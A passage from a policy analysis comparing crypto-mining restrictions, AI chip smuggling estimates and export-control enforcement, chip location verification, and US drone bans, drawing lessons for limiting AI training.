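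It is too early to know where the rejected projects will go, but what happened with crypto mining suggests that many will move to nearby counties that want the tax revenue. That would satisfy voters who were worried about noise or a local river. It might not protect voters from higher electricity bills, because a utility usually serves many towns and may spread the cost of new power lines among all of them. Developers may also convert old crypto mines, which already have grid connections, if the local measure restricts only new construction.

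The votes could still reduce total building if suitable sites are scarce. Forty refusals in a country with about 3,100 counties don't make sites scarce, but a statewide ban in a place with plenty of spare power might. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in 2025, and its mining has since dropped from a peak of about 27.5 EH/s to 23 EH/s. Bitcoin's falling price probably contributed, but a government that controls new connections can at least stop an industry from growing.

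### Would one country's AI limit move the work?

If a single country limited AI training, most of the work would probably move abroad, though more slowly than mining did. Some companies could stay and rent computing power abroad, unless the law also covered rental.

The United States is in a stronger position than China was in 2021 because it can restrict exports of the hardware. China let its miners leave with their machines, and many were soon running again abroad. The United States could pair a limit on training with a rule against using American chips abroad for the same purpose. Developers in China could still use domestic chips and any American ones they already had.

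Building new sites takes time, so a national limit would cause some delay even if developers could move abroad. China's mining ban automatically raised the rewards for miners elsewhere because miners share a fixed payout. AI developers don't, so one country's limit would not benefit foreign developers as automatically, though they would still gain customers and perhaps cheaper chips. The worst outcome would be the same training going ahead in countries with weaker safety rules, much as mining moved to Kazakhstan's coal plants. A government could accept that if it were worried only about its own grid, but not if it were worried about dangerous models.

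### Could a large training site stay hidden?

A government looking for a site that draws 140 megawatts would find it. The site would use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, day and night, and the grid operator would have to plan for it. Some Chinese miners avoid the grid by generating their own power, but a site this large would need fuel deliveries or a pipeline, and its power plant would be easy to spot.

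An illegal training site would be easier to hide than a mine disguised as a data centre, because it would be a real data centre. Its owner could say that it was answering customers' questions with an existing model. The Fuzhou case suggests that this deception could last for years with help from the right official. At typical ratings of about 1.3 kilowatts per mining machine and 120 watts per graphics processor, the equipment in the Genesis lawsuit would have drawn around 145 megawatts, as much as the 100,000 H100s. A national government could also hide a site from foreigners by keeping them out, and this is the main difficulty for an international cap on training.

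A developer willing to train for a year could use a much smaller site. If each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 7,900 of them could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in that time. They would draw about 11 megawatts, as much as 3,400 mining machines. China's underground miners use roughly 200 times as much power. An inspector who relied on electricity data alone could easily overlook a site of this size among factories and ordinary data centres. The developer would have more trouble buying 7,900 advanced chips unnoticed.

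## Smuggling and the capacity to enforce: AI chip export controls

Smugglers have brought far more than 7,900 restricted chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power, and about as much as xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

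### Two ways to count smuggled chips

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, usually through a broker. Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways, one based on chips leaving the lawful supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

For diversion, it collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged shipments add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch marked the figure down. It then scaled the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In simplified form,

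smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected.

Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived. The true total would then be about 190,000 if four-fifths of all smuggling comes to light, 600,000 if a quarter does, and 1.5 million if a tenth does.

The main uncertainty is the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch's middle value is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. Epoch assumed a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a regular smuggler can often uncover earlier deals.

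Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of brokers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so brokers look for customers fairly openly and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 brokers that year, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips each. For example, 75 brokers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch then increased its estimate to include buyers who arrange their own smuggling, assuming that brokers handle about 82% of the trade.

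The diversion method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale method about 700,000. The two estimates are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but the methods are not fully independent. Both rely on press investigations and include a few of the same cases.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling for 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added an estimate for 2025. The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The CNAS figure is a number of chips, and the rest are in H100-equivalents.

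| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Epoch estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025 and ChinaTalk estimates 216,000, but they disagree more about which chips these were. Epoch assumed that about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. ChinaTalk counts one B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

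All three ranges overlap, but they confirm each other less than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS work would affect all three. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000, after prosecutors announced charges in the Supermicro case.

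### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

AI chips can be diverted because they change hands several times before reaching a user. A chip may go from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale gives someone a chance to redirect it. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that most chips are also made outside the United States, which makes it harder for American officials to notice diversion or intervene.

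The largest case concerns servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, one of its founders, and two other people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that a front company ordered servers it had no capacity to use, that brokers sent most of them on to China, and that the defendants kept dummy servers to fool inspectors.

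One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his trial is due in March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Despite Sun's plea, no court has yet established the $2.5 billion total. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million of servers reached China.

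The second-largest entry on Epoch's list is Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). No charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

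Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, or 89%. The figure for another company, Hao Global, by contrast, comes from a plea deal, which indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China, less than 1% of the alleged total. If the missing Megaspeed chips are found in a Malaysian warehouse, Epoch will have to lower its estimate.

Other evidence makes it unlikely that the whole problem is exaggerated. Kondi's report for the research group C4ADS, *Covert Compute* (2026), used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace the likely routes of restricted chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Taiwan reportedly indicted Nvidia employees in August 2026 over illegal exports of AI servers to China (Dent, 2026).

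### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a breach earns the seller G if it succeeds. The authorities punish the seller with probability p, in which case the seller loses the gain and a further amount F. On average the seller makes

(1 − p) × G − p × F,

which is negative when

F > G(1 − p) ÷ p.

Epoch's list includes a deal in which chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million resold for $103 million, so a G of $50 million is realistic for a large shipment. If p is 25%, F must exceed

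$50 million × 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = $150 million.

The answer changes quickly with p.

| Chance of punishment | Loss needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 25% | $150 million |
| 50% | $50 million |

Raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 25% therefore helps as much as tripling the penalty.

Epoch's 25% is the share of smuggled computing power that is detected, sometimes by reporters, who have no power to punish the sellers. If the authorities punish one in three detected sellers, p falls to about 8% and F has to exceed $550 million.

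Fines may not reach that level. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, which for this deal would be about $100 million at the manufacturer's price or $206 million at the resale price. A front company with no money would pay neither. Forfeiture, in which a court confiscates the proceeds, also matters because the formula assumes that a punished seller loses the gain. Deterring a seller who keeps it would take a penalty of more than G ÷ p, or $200 million when p is 25%.

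Prison is hard to value in dollars. The defendants in the Supermicro case face up to 20 years if convicted. For a well-paid executive, even a small chance of that may outweigh any plausible share of the profit. The risk of prison should worry a broker in China much less, because American courts can't easily reach anyone there.

### Penalties and inspections

The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed roughly $324 million in penalties in 2025, of which $216 million was criminal and $108 million civil. Cadence, a chip-design software firm, paid $95 million of the civil penalties for exporting software and hardware to Chinese organisations on the Entity List. That is a serious breach, but it differs from moving servers through front companies.

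By a rough calculation, these penalties are small compared with the profits from smuggling. The servers in the Supermicro indictment work out at about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion. If they resold for 1.5 times that price, the low end of the markup Epoch considers likely, the sellers made about $6 billion before expenses. BIS penalties for all goods in 2024 and 2025 came to about $340 million, or 6% of that profit.

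The comparison is somewhat unfair to BIS. Cases take years, so the penalties for smuggling in 2025 may come in 2028. The sellers also had to pay for shipping, front companies and perhaps bribes. BIS credits its investigations with 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 and 2,668 months of imprisonment, an average of 41 months per conviction, but those cases include guns, drugs and stolen vehicles as well as technology. After any reasonable adjustment, smuggling chips was still profitable on average.

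BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before BIS granted a licence, or about one for every 565 applications. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did 88% of the checks. The annual report mentions a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but gives no figures for staff or budget. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained" and cracking down on smuggling as "almost impossible".

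Enforcement in 2025 also had problems that more money would not have fixed. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China came almost to a halt that year, according to a CBS News report quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators were reportedly so frustrated by interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official said. The department says it acted "strictly by the book" in the Megaspeed case. Most of the accusations come from unnamed officials. If the accusations are true, the chance of punishment for chip smuggling probably fell in 2025, even though BIS's total penalties rose steeply.

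### The licence for New Matrix

Officials also have to know whom they are approving. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted Chinese firm, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). It was 17 months old, and its website listed no employees, vacancies or company history, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* says the *Times* investigation found similar problems at a second company.

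An empty office does not prove that New Matrix planned to divert chips, since a young company might work from somewhere other than its listed address. The reports also don't give the number of chips it was allowed to handle or show whether it received any. But a visit before approval would have raised the question of diversion, and it would have cost very little compared with an order that could be worth millions of dollars.

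Haste may be part of the explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. More inspectors would help BIS only if their superiors gave them time to inspect.

### How location verification works

Location verification means checking where a chip is after its sale. BIS has "no reliable way" to do this now, as Tao Burga of IFP put it in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

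CSET's researchers compared five approaches:

- physical inspections
- inspections by video
- inspections in which the owner mails in chips
- inventory software
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, studying the networks a chip connects to, and timing its replies to trusted servers

Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which uses timed replies, were judged to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

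The ping method relies on the limited speed of signals. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in a Malaysian data centre just across the border, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can't make a chip seem closer than it is, because they can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster.

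A slow reply is less informative, because one that takes 30 milliseconds might come from Shenzhen or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested network. Officials can send many messages and use the fastest reply, which filters out most temporary delays.

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is a strong result, but it depends on whether the scenarios cover the conditions officials would face. CSET still wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious ping results, which can show that a chip is missing but not why.

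Pings would also make it much harder to pass off dummy servers as real ones, as allegedly happened in the Supermicro case. A dummy with the right label may satisfy a hurried inspector, but it can't send a valid reply without the chip's secret key.

### The limits of location verification

Each chip needs a key to prove its identity in a location check. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract this key. A smuggler could then put the key in a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer for a chip in China. The paper proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware. This method recognised up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

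Chips can also stop reporting because they break, sit in storage, or are in a data centre that its owner has disconnected from the internet for security. Officials will waste time on honest owners if they treat every such chip as smuggled, but if they ignore missing reports, smugglers can avoid detection by disconnecting their chips. A sensible rule would require owners to explain missing reports after a certain period and let inspectors visit if the explanation is poor, so it would also need inspectors.

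A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents without a licence would pass every location check. And a requirement for future exports would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, because nobody would have to modify them.

Pings can still be useful, though these are good reasons not to rely on them alone. Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as finding and disrupting large smuggling rings, since stopping every shipment is impossible. Extracting keys from 50,000 chips would be slow and expensive, and one mistake could expose the whole operation. Location verification would raise the cost of smuggling and the chance of punishment, but CSET considers it impossible to know how many smugglers that would deter.

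### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that can show whether someone has diverted them. Companies could use inspections or attestations, which are signed statements about where their chips are, instead of a ping, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

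That flexibility could make the law much weaker than its supporters expect. Commerce would choose which mechanism counts, and a company that has diverted its chips will readily sign a false statement. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections when it should require random ones. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips or prepare an excuse. Random visits don't have to be thorough to be effective. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

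The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's view has some independent support. Nvidia already offers customers a tool that may indicate which country their chips are in, and Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists several methods that could be ready in about a year.

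As of early December 2026, the bill had not become law. Its supporters want to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that this route prevents proper debate. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of tougher chip bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

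### How much the smuggling matters

People who think the controls have failed can point to the quantity of chips smuggled. ChinaTalk estimates that China has obtained about as much foreign computing power through smuggling as through legal purchases. The low end of Epoch's range is 290,000 H100-equivalents. A developer could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a year with 7,900 of these, so even the low estimate would be enough for at least 36 developers to do so.

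Supporters can reply that China still has a small part of the world's computing power. The table shows ChinaTalk's median estimates.

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

China had access to roughly 14% of the world total of about 20 million. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with the top of Epoch's range, 1.6 million, raises that share only to about 20%. More than a third of ChinaTalk's total was rented, mostly lawfully, so it came from a gap in the rules rather than smuggling.

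China's purchases without the controls are harder to estimate. If its companies would have bought a fifth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would have bought 4 million. They legally bought 460,000, about 3.5 million fewer, and smuggling at Epoch's median estimate made up less than a fifth of that shortfall. China's one-fifth share is only an assumption, but smuggling could have cancelled most of the controls' effect only if the controls had reduced legal sales to China very little.

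A smuggled chip is probably also worth less to its owner than a legal one. Buyers pay a large markup, and ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia will not service smuggled chips, so it is unclear how well they work in large clusters. Many sales are small. One broker described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, but another described a single order of 2,000, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

On balance, the evidence favours supporters of the controls if the aim is to limit China's share of the world's computing power, but critics if it is to prevent any Chinese developer from training a particular kind of model. No plausible improvement in enforcement would alone achieve the second aim, because a developer needs only a small fraction of the chips already smuggled.

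Legal sales could soon matter as much as smuggling. The Trump administration approved 579,868 H200s for Chinese companies, according to the investment blog post *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026). The figure is plausible because Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland, according to *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). An H200 is as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would add nearly as much computing power as Epoch estimates smugglers delivered in two years. The Chinese government had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports, so it was keeping most of them out for the moment.

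## Banning products already in wide use: drones

A government that bans a product millions of people already own can order owners to give it up, which is expensive and angers people who broke no law when they bought it. Or it can exempt the units already in use, but then whatever risk justified the ban remains until those units wear out.

Some American drone rules make owners identify themselves, and others try to get Chinese drones out of the market. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast a fleet of 955,000 commercial and 1.82 million recreational drones by 2027, according to GAO. Many drones in the United States come from DJI, a Chinese company that is the world's largest drone maker.

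### Registration and Taylor v. Huerta

In December 2015 the FAA ordered hobbyists to register any drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds, for a five-dollar fee. About 760,000 did so, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody knew how many owners had ignored the rule.

The registration rule also had a legal defect. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. John Taylor, a hobbyist in Washington, D.C., sued, and in *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) a federal appeals court agreed that the registration rule violated that ban. Lawfare recounts that Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the opinion. Congress restored the rule in December 2017 with a single sentence in a defence bill.

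The registration rule lapsed for about seven months because of a flaw in its text, which Congress easily fixed. The practical weakness was harder to fix. A registration number on a drone's casing helps the police only if they have the drone, and the drones that worry them are usually in the air.

### Remote ID

The FAA responded with Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate". Under a rule issued in January 2021, most drones must broadcast an identifying number, their position, and the position of the operator or the take-off point. Owners of older drones can either attach a broadcast module or fly only at approved sites.

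The rule was hard to apply to people who already owned drones. The FAA set a September 2023 deadline for operators but put off enforcement until March 2024 because modules were scarce and it had approved few sites. Applying the rule only to new drones would have avoided the delay but left existing drones unidentified for years.

Even when a drone complies, its broadcast doesn't contain the owner's name, so an officer needs a receiver and a way to look up the number in the FAA's records. In June 2024 GAO reported that the police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, and that some lacked the equipment to receive the signal. Fox News reported that nearly a year after the FAA announced a database for local police, they still could not search it themselves.

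So the government burdened owners before it had given the police the means to benefit. The same problem could arise with AI chips if Congress required location verification but BIS had nobody to follow up on the results.

### Bans on government purchases

Restrictions on Chinese drones began with the government's own purchases. The Pentagon lists DJI among the companies it considers linked to China's military, and the Defense Department may not contract with listed companies (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). A December 2023 law extended limits on buying Chinese drones to federal agencies generally.

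Several states went further. In 2023 Florida required police, fire departments and other public bodies to stop flying Chinese-made drones, including ones they already owned. The legislature then set aside $25 million to help replace them. If each replacement costs $15,000, the money would buy about 1,670 drones for the whole state, with nothing left for batteries, software or training.

Suppose a department has 20 drones that cost $5,000 each, and the approved alternatives cost $15,000 each. Replacing all 20 would cost $300,000, three times what the department originally paid. If it has only $100,000, it can replace six and must ground the other fourteen.

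Florida quickly got Chinese drones out of public service, which an exemption would not have done. But the state had no such control over private owners, who could keep flying the same models over the same places.

### The FCC listing of December 2025

The national restrictions came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most devices that use radio before anyone can import or sell them. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk and does not approve new models of anything on the list.

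In December 2024 Congress gave the security agencies a year to examine the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel. If the agencies did not finish, the FCC would have to list both companies anyway. PetaPixel's *DJI’s Drones, Both Branded and Disguised, Are Even Closer* (2025) reported that the audit moved very slowly and that customs officers had been blocking DJI shipments since 2024, before any formal ban.

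On 22 December 2025 the FCC listed every drone and critical drone component made outside the United States, whichever company made it. DJI and Autel got stricter treatment. Their products would stay on the list even if the companies moved production to the United States or licensed their designs to an American company, according to the law firm Wiley's *In Unexpected First of Its Kind Action*.

The listing did not affect models the FCC had already approved. In its announcement, the FCC (2025) promised to act "without disrupting ongoing use" of those drones. Shops could also keep selling them.

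The FCC then narrowed the ban on new models as well. By late July 2026 it had exempted:

- drones on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list of cleared models
- drones assembled in the United States with at least 65% American components by value
- foreign drones that the Pentagon had approved individually, after the maker committed to move production to the United States
- toy drones

The first two exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, but the FCC (2026) extended them by a year and removed the end date for the third. It also issued a limited waiver for software updates to approved drones (Wiley, *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup*). The waiver was sensible because drones are more dangerous without security patches.

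### From new models to old ones

Exempting approved models made the listing tolerable to users but was hard to reconcile with the reason for the listing. If a new DJI drone could send sensitive data to China, an already approved one presumably could too.

In October 2025, the FCC created a procedure for stopping imports and sales of an approved product without cancelling the approval. It first used the procedure in June 2026, on older equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, pointed out that the FCC could now use the same procedure on every approved DJI model.

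In July the FCC proposed using it on drones. One proposal covered nine companies, most of them suspected of selling DJI hardware under other names. A second covered categories of foreign drones that the FCC called "military-grade", including drones with thermal cameras or LiDAR (which measures distance with lasers), drones that spray pesticide, and any drone of 55 pounds or more. DJI called this a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*. *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reported that comments on the second proposal closed on 2 September.

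| | Listing of December 2025 | Proposals of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New foreign models | No approval unless exempt | No change |
| Approved models on sale | Sales continue | Sales of some would stop |
| Drones already bought | Owners may keep flying | Owners may keep flying |

Suppose a drone model approved in 2025 lasts five years in use. If dealers sell it until 2029, the last ones would fly until 2034. If the FCC stops sales at the end of 2026, the last ones would fly until 2031. The stricter rule would remove the drones three years sooner, but some would still fly for five years after sales stop.

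Warning people of a sales ban also gives them a reason to stock up. The FCC made its prohibition on Huawei and the others effective ten days after publication, because a longer wait could have encouraged importers to rush in more equipment. The drone proposals gave dealers at least a month and a half of warning before the FCC could make a decision.

In February 2026, DJI asked the Ninth Circuit to review the listing, arguing that the FCC had exceeded its powers, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment (DJI, 2026). The government asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because a bureau within the FCC had issued the notice and the full commission had not yet ruled (FCC, *Respondents' Motion to Dismiss*). DJI replied that the listing had immediately stopped it from selling new products. Wiley observes that the commission has no firm deadline to rule, so a company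 can be under a ban for a long time before any judge considers it.

The FCC's power to revoke existing product approvals on security grounds looks fairly secure for now. At a hearing, appeals judges seemed unpersuaded by Hikvision's argument that the agency lacks this power, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*.

### The same drone under another name

A ban on a named company gives that company a reason to sell under other names. The FCC's *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Covered UAS* (2026) collects evidence that several little-known brands were selling DJI designs. A teardown of Cogito's Specta Air found "striking similarities" to the DJI Air 3, inside and out. SZ Knowact's Skyrover X1 closely resembles DJI's Mini 4 Pro and has a similar radio design. Xtra sold cameras that reportedly contained code copied from DJI's.

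Much of this evidence comes from hobbyists, and the FCC's footnotes cite Reddit threads, a Facebook video and YouTube reviews. Similar hardware doesn't prove common ownership either, because two companies can buy from the same supplier. The companies' own applications are better evidence. Three companies, Lyno Dynamics, Spatial Hover and Skyhigh Tech, had sent the FCC antenna documents that still carried the branding or name of a company Congress had singled out.

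The FCC wrote to eight of the companies in March and May 2026, and none answered as required. In July it suspended the codes they need to apply for new approvals. It also proposed fines of $25,000 each for ten firms that had ignored its questions, according to sUAS News' *‘Shell game’ exposed* (2026). A seller making $200 on each drone would recover the fine after 125 sales. Losing the right to import is a much more serious threat, and it doesn't require the FCC to find someone to pay a fine.

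The ninth company, XAG, makes agricultural drones under its own name in China. It asked for 60 more days to find out whether Chinese export law allowed it to answer two of the questions. The FCC replied that American law has no exception for this. Foreign AI developers could face the same conflict if an American regulator asked them about their chips or training runs.

Anzu Robotics is a harder case because it is based in the United States and did respond, confidentially. The FCC relies on reports that Anzu's drones use technology licensed from DJI, which the 2024 law covers, and on the company's own statement that it makes nearly all the parts in Malaysia. Such a licensing deal was lawful when approved and isn't obviously a disguise, but it may make little difference to security whether the design came through a licence or through subterfuge.

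Exemptions also encourage false claims. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* reports that in July the FCC began proceedings to revoke two approvals held by Odyssey Robot, which the agency accuses of falsely claiming to make its drone in the United States. It also reports that the FCC took action against a Chinese laboratory accused of falsifying test results across thousands of applications.

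The relabelling was not well hidden. Hobbyists published the Cogito teardown in March 2024, more than two years before the FCC proposed to act. But DJI was not on the Covered List for most of that time, so selling its designs under another name broke no FCC ban. The FCC made its proposal about seven months after the listing. Shell companies in chip smuggling are harder to spot, because the public does not buy their servers and take them apart.

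### Is the security case good enough?

The official finding behind the listing cites unauthorised surveillance, theft of sensitive data and weaknesses in the supply chain. A drone that inspects power stations or follows police operations collects information a foreign intelligence service would want. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on these risks in 2024. Dependence is also a danger, because if most drones come from China, Beijing could cut off spare parts in a crisis. XAG's request for time suggests that Chinese companies may not be free to cooperate with American officials even when they want to.

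Other reasons are weaker. Hogan Lovells reports that the finding also cited the need to protect events such as the 2026 World Cup, and the use of drones as weapons by criminals and terrorists, who could use American drones just as well. The data argument doesn't obviously justify banning drones from allied countries either, although the supply argument might.

There is less public evidence against DJI than the strength of the measures would suggest. On 14 August 2026 an appeals court found that a lower court had been wrong to rely only on unclassified material in concluding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and sent the case back. DJI took the ruling as support for its position that it is not a military company. But the court did not clear DJI, and the Pentagon had listed the company again in June for further reasons that the judges did not assess, DroneLife (2026) reported.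 The case concerned military ties, and a company without any could still make a drone that leaks data.

Users need to know what they would fly instead. Rescue teams use drones with thermal cameras to find missing people at night, and farmers use spraying drones on fields that are too wet or steep for a tractor. The FCC's "military-grade" category includes both. Owners could keep their drones, but that right would be worth much less once spare parts ran out. The proposals also cover critical components, so a farmer with an XAG sprayer might be unable to replace a broken controller.

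Supporters answer that the ban will create an American industry. The FCC says more than $4 billion has gone to US-based drone companies and related producers since December 2025. ASIS International doubts that American companies can fill the gap soon, because China still dominates the market for parts as well as finished drones. Investment today may produce good drones in three years, but a sheriff who has to ground a drone needs a replacement this month. American manufacturers, some of which lobbied for the restrictions, benefit whether or not they can fill the gap soon.

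The government could have restricted Chinese drones by use, keeping them away from military bases and power stations while letting farmers spray soybeans with them. This would have been more precise, but it would have required more enforcement because someone would have had to monitor where each drone flew, and Remote ID has not yet given local police a good way to do that.

### The installed base in AI

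AI has at least three installed bases, and they differ in how easily a government could recall them.

A government recalling chips already sold would deal with far fewer owners than one recalling drones, but compensating them would be expensive. Buying back 100,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion, or 120 times what Florida set aside for drones.

Old chips matter less as the world's stock of computing power grows. If that stock doubled every year, the chips in use when a new rule took effect would make up half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. Even so, the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents could in theory complete about 2,500 training runs a year, each using 10^26 operations.

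**Downloaded models.** A government can order websites to remove open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, and order companies to stop using them. Large companies would mostly obey. But the government couldn't find the copies on private computers, because those copies don't broadcast their identity and location the way drones with Remote ID do.

An exemption for existing copies of a model would also last longer than one for drones. Exempt drones eventually wear out as batteries fail and propellers break, but a model file will work as well in ten years as it does today. The old model matters less as better ones appear, unless the worry is a particular ability it already has.

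A company could easily relabel a restricted developer's open-weight model by training it a little further and selling it under a new name. An inspector with access to both sets of weights could probably spot the connection by comparing them. Outsiders would see only the model's answers, which are weaker evidence than an antenna diagram with another company's logo on it.

Recalling an AI service that businesses rely on is technically simple, but it disrupts the customers. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one model would need time to test another, and might have nothing to switch to if the ban covered all comparable models. Officials would come under strong pressure to exempt existing users, starting with their own agencies. The FCC's drone proposals, for example, exempt imports for the federal government's use.

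### Why future training is easier to restrict

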